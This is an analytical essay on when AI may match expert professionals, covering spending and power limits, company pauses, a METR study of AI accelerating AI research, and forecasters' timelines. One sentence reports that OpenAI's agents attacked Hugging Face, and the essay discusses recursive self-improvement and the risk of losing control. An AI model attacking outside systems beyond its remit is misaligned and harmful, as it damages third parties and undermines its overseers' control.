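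The budget can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Four more years at 77% would bring their spending to $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than twice the combined earnings of American workers in GDPval's 44 occupations. Investors would probably not fund that unless AI were already doing a large share of professional work.

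Electricity sets a similar limit. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists the largest operating site at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site with 100 times the computing in 2030 would need about 19 such reactors, even if computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.5 each year. Companies can spread the work over many sites, but they still need the power. So if models haven't reached the threshold by about 2030, the argument from the trend weakens each year, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate a 2026 doubling time into the 2030s.

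The money could also run short sooner. In October, OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger. But Todd notes that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached a yearly rate of $100 billion by July, above the $90 billion that superforecasters (people with excellent records at forecasting world events) had expected by the end of the year. Both can be true, because OpenAI's own projections were more ambitious than the superforecasters'. Investors' confidence can also change quickly. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, the stock market fell so far in November that President Trump stepped in to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia.

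### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down deliberately. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it stopped training its most capable models, according to the Associated Press, and then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. It still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

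If every company paused, the threshold would be delayed by roughly the length of the pause. With a four-month doubling time, a universal six-month pause in the trend would move the date when agents reach month-long tasks from May to November 2027. A pause by one company would delay progress in the best available agent by less, since its competitors would continue.

Lasting limits on the pace would have a larger effect. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out what he thinks AI legislation should contain in a second essay on pacing, and that OpenAI has suggested its pretraining loss as a measure that could help. No cap yet exists on how fast the loss may fall, but if governments ever set one, the date would depend on its level.

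### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If this speeds up research a lot, dates projected from past doubling times will be too late. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve themselves with little human help, and each generation takes less time to develop than the last.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers attributed about 80% of the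 acceleration to the use of AI, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. METR's central figure on Anthropic's index is that progress is 1.9 times as fast, in which case AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that the index covers easy-to-verify tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, which saw the internal figures, says it is confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause.

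METR's own time horizon figures give some reason to doubt that general progress has doubled in speed. If it had, the doubling time should have fallen from four months to about two, but the figure reported in November was 3.6 months. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference, since METR counted them at Anthropic but they don't appear in public results.

A rule called Amdahl's law shows why large gains on some tasks add up to much less overall. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

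$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}$$

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if 55% of the work went 12 times faster, research as a whole would only go twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up of research overall requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

The remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to agents. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The median OpenAI researcher still said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep agents for three months. If a team's output were proportional to its size, agents would be making each person about 1.7 times as productive.

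In Newman's slow scenario from early 2025, AI also doubled the speed of research but didn't produce the new concepts needed for further progress. A doubling is therefore compatible with both slow and fast scenarios. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the study.

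Others reacted much more strongly. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*.

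The twofold speed-up matters even to people who expect a long wait. Karpathy's estimate of "about a decade", made in October 2025, leaves about nine years. If all the remaining research went twice as fast, including work on problems he considers unsolved, such as continual learning, it would take about four and a half. But research into those problems would probably speed up less, because AI mainly speeds up work with clear goals, and METR found models weak at designing new tests.

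### Current forecasts and what they predict

Forecasters who give different dates are often predicting different things.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What has to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 50% by 2028 as of September 2026, brought forward in November | Minimal AGI, able to do the cognitive tasks people typically do |
| Demis Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
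| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | End of 2027 in the original scenario | Software tasks that take a person over a year |
| Astral Codex Ten | 25% by 2027 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | The first general AI system |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
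| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | The same |
| Gary Marcus | Not this decade | AGI as Hassabis defines it |

Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 was one of the steadiest in the field, and he was still comfortable with it in September, according to CNA. On 25 November, five days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, he moved his timeline forward, VentureBeat reports. His test for minimal AGI is demanding in that teams of people with full access to the system must search for months without finding a typical human task it fails. An agent could match the median expert at most professional work well before it passed this test.

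Hassabis has changed his mind much faster. In December 2025 and January 2026, he said AGI was five to ten years away. In May, according to Marcus, he said 2030 "plus or minus a year". By October he said two to three years, though The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier estimates. So his expected date moved about four years earlier in ten months.

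Tom's Guide attributes part of this change to the progress of agents. It also reports that Hassabis admitted he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount that language a little. But he still uses the strict definition that includes the Einstein test. If he is right, agents should match the median expert before 2028 or 2029, because a system with every human cognitive ability could surely do ordinary professional work.

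Marcus says AGI by Hassabis's definition isn't even close. The median-expert threshold is much lower, so an early date for it wouldn't contradict his forecast, but his separate objections to the reliability of language models would count against an early date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look like the strongest opposition to short timelines, but they are for an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every such occupation, which is far beyond one that matches half of them in most. The same panel could consistently expect the median-expert threshold to be met many years earlier. The dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which reports a survey from April and May. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts consider 80% likely, so the 2050 date corresponds to a roughly 40% chance of AGI by then.

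Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, defines each of its two milestones by a set of tests. The easier milestone includes school mathematics and an old video game. The harder one requires a robot to assemble a model car, so forecasts of it are partly about robotics, which the median-expert threshold leaves out.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as its most likely scenario. Todd cites the group's estimate that events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. If that continues, the milestones it placed at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. METR found that agents can do tasks that take people about one working week, which puts them behind the scenario, where they can by now do tasks that take months.

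### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd and the AI Forecast Ledger both graded past forecasts and got almost opposite results. Todd found that nearly everyone, including himself, had underestimated progress over 18 months. The Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by early September and rated four of them too optimistic.

| Forecast | Date or level expected | Result |
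|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | Riemann proof with Claude, November 2026 |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Correct |
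| Geoffrey Hinton: radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman: agents join the workforce | 2025 | Wrong |

The choice of forecasts explains some of the disagreement. The Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold, while Todd graded his own and other people's numerical estimates. The forecasts also cover different subjects. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with checkable answers and overestimated how quickly it would take over people's work. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP, as he and most forecasters expected.

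A forecaster who corrects for past errors should move dates for mathematics and coding benchmarks earlier, but be more cautious about moving dates for the median-expert threshold, because it also depends on work involving clients, colleagues and judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

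Todd describes two mistakes in his own forecasts. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, when it is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who makes the second mistake will dismiss a new test as far too hard for AI shortly before models master it.

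Leaders of AI companies were the main group Todd found too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI by his definition would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, although a factor taken from such short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.
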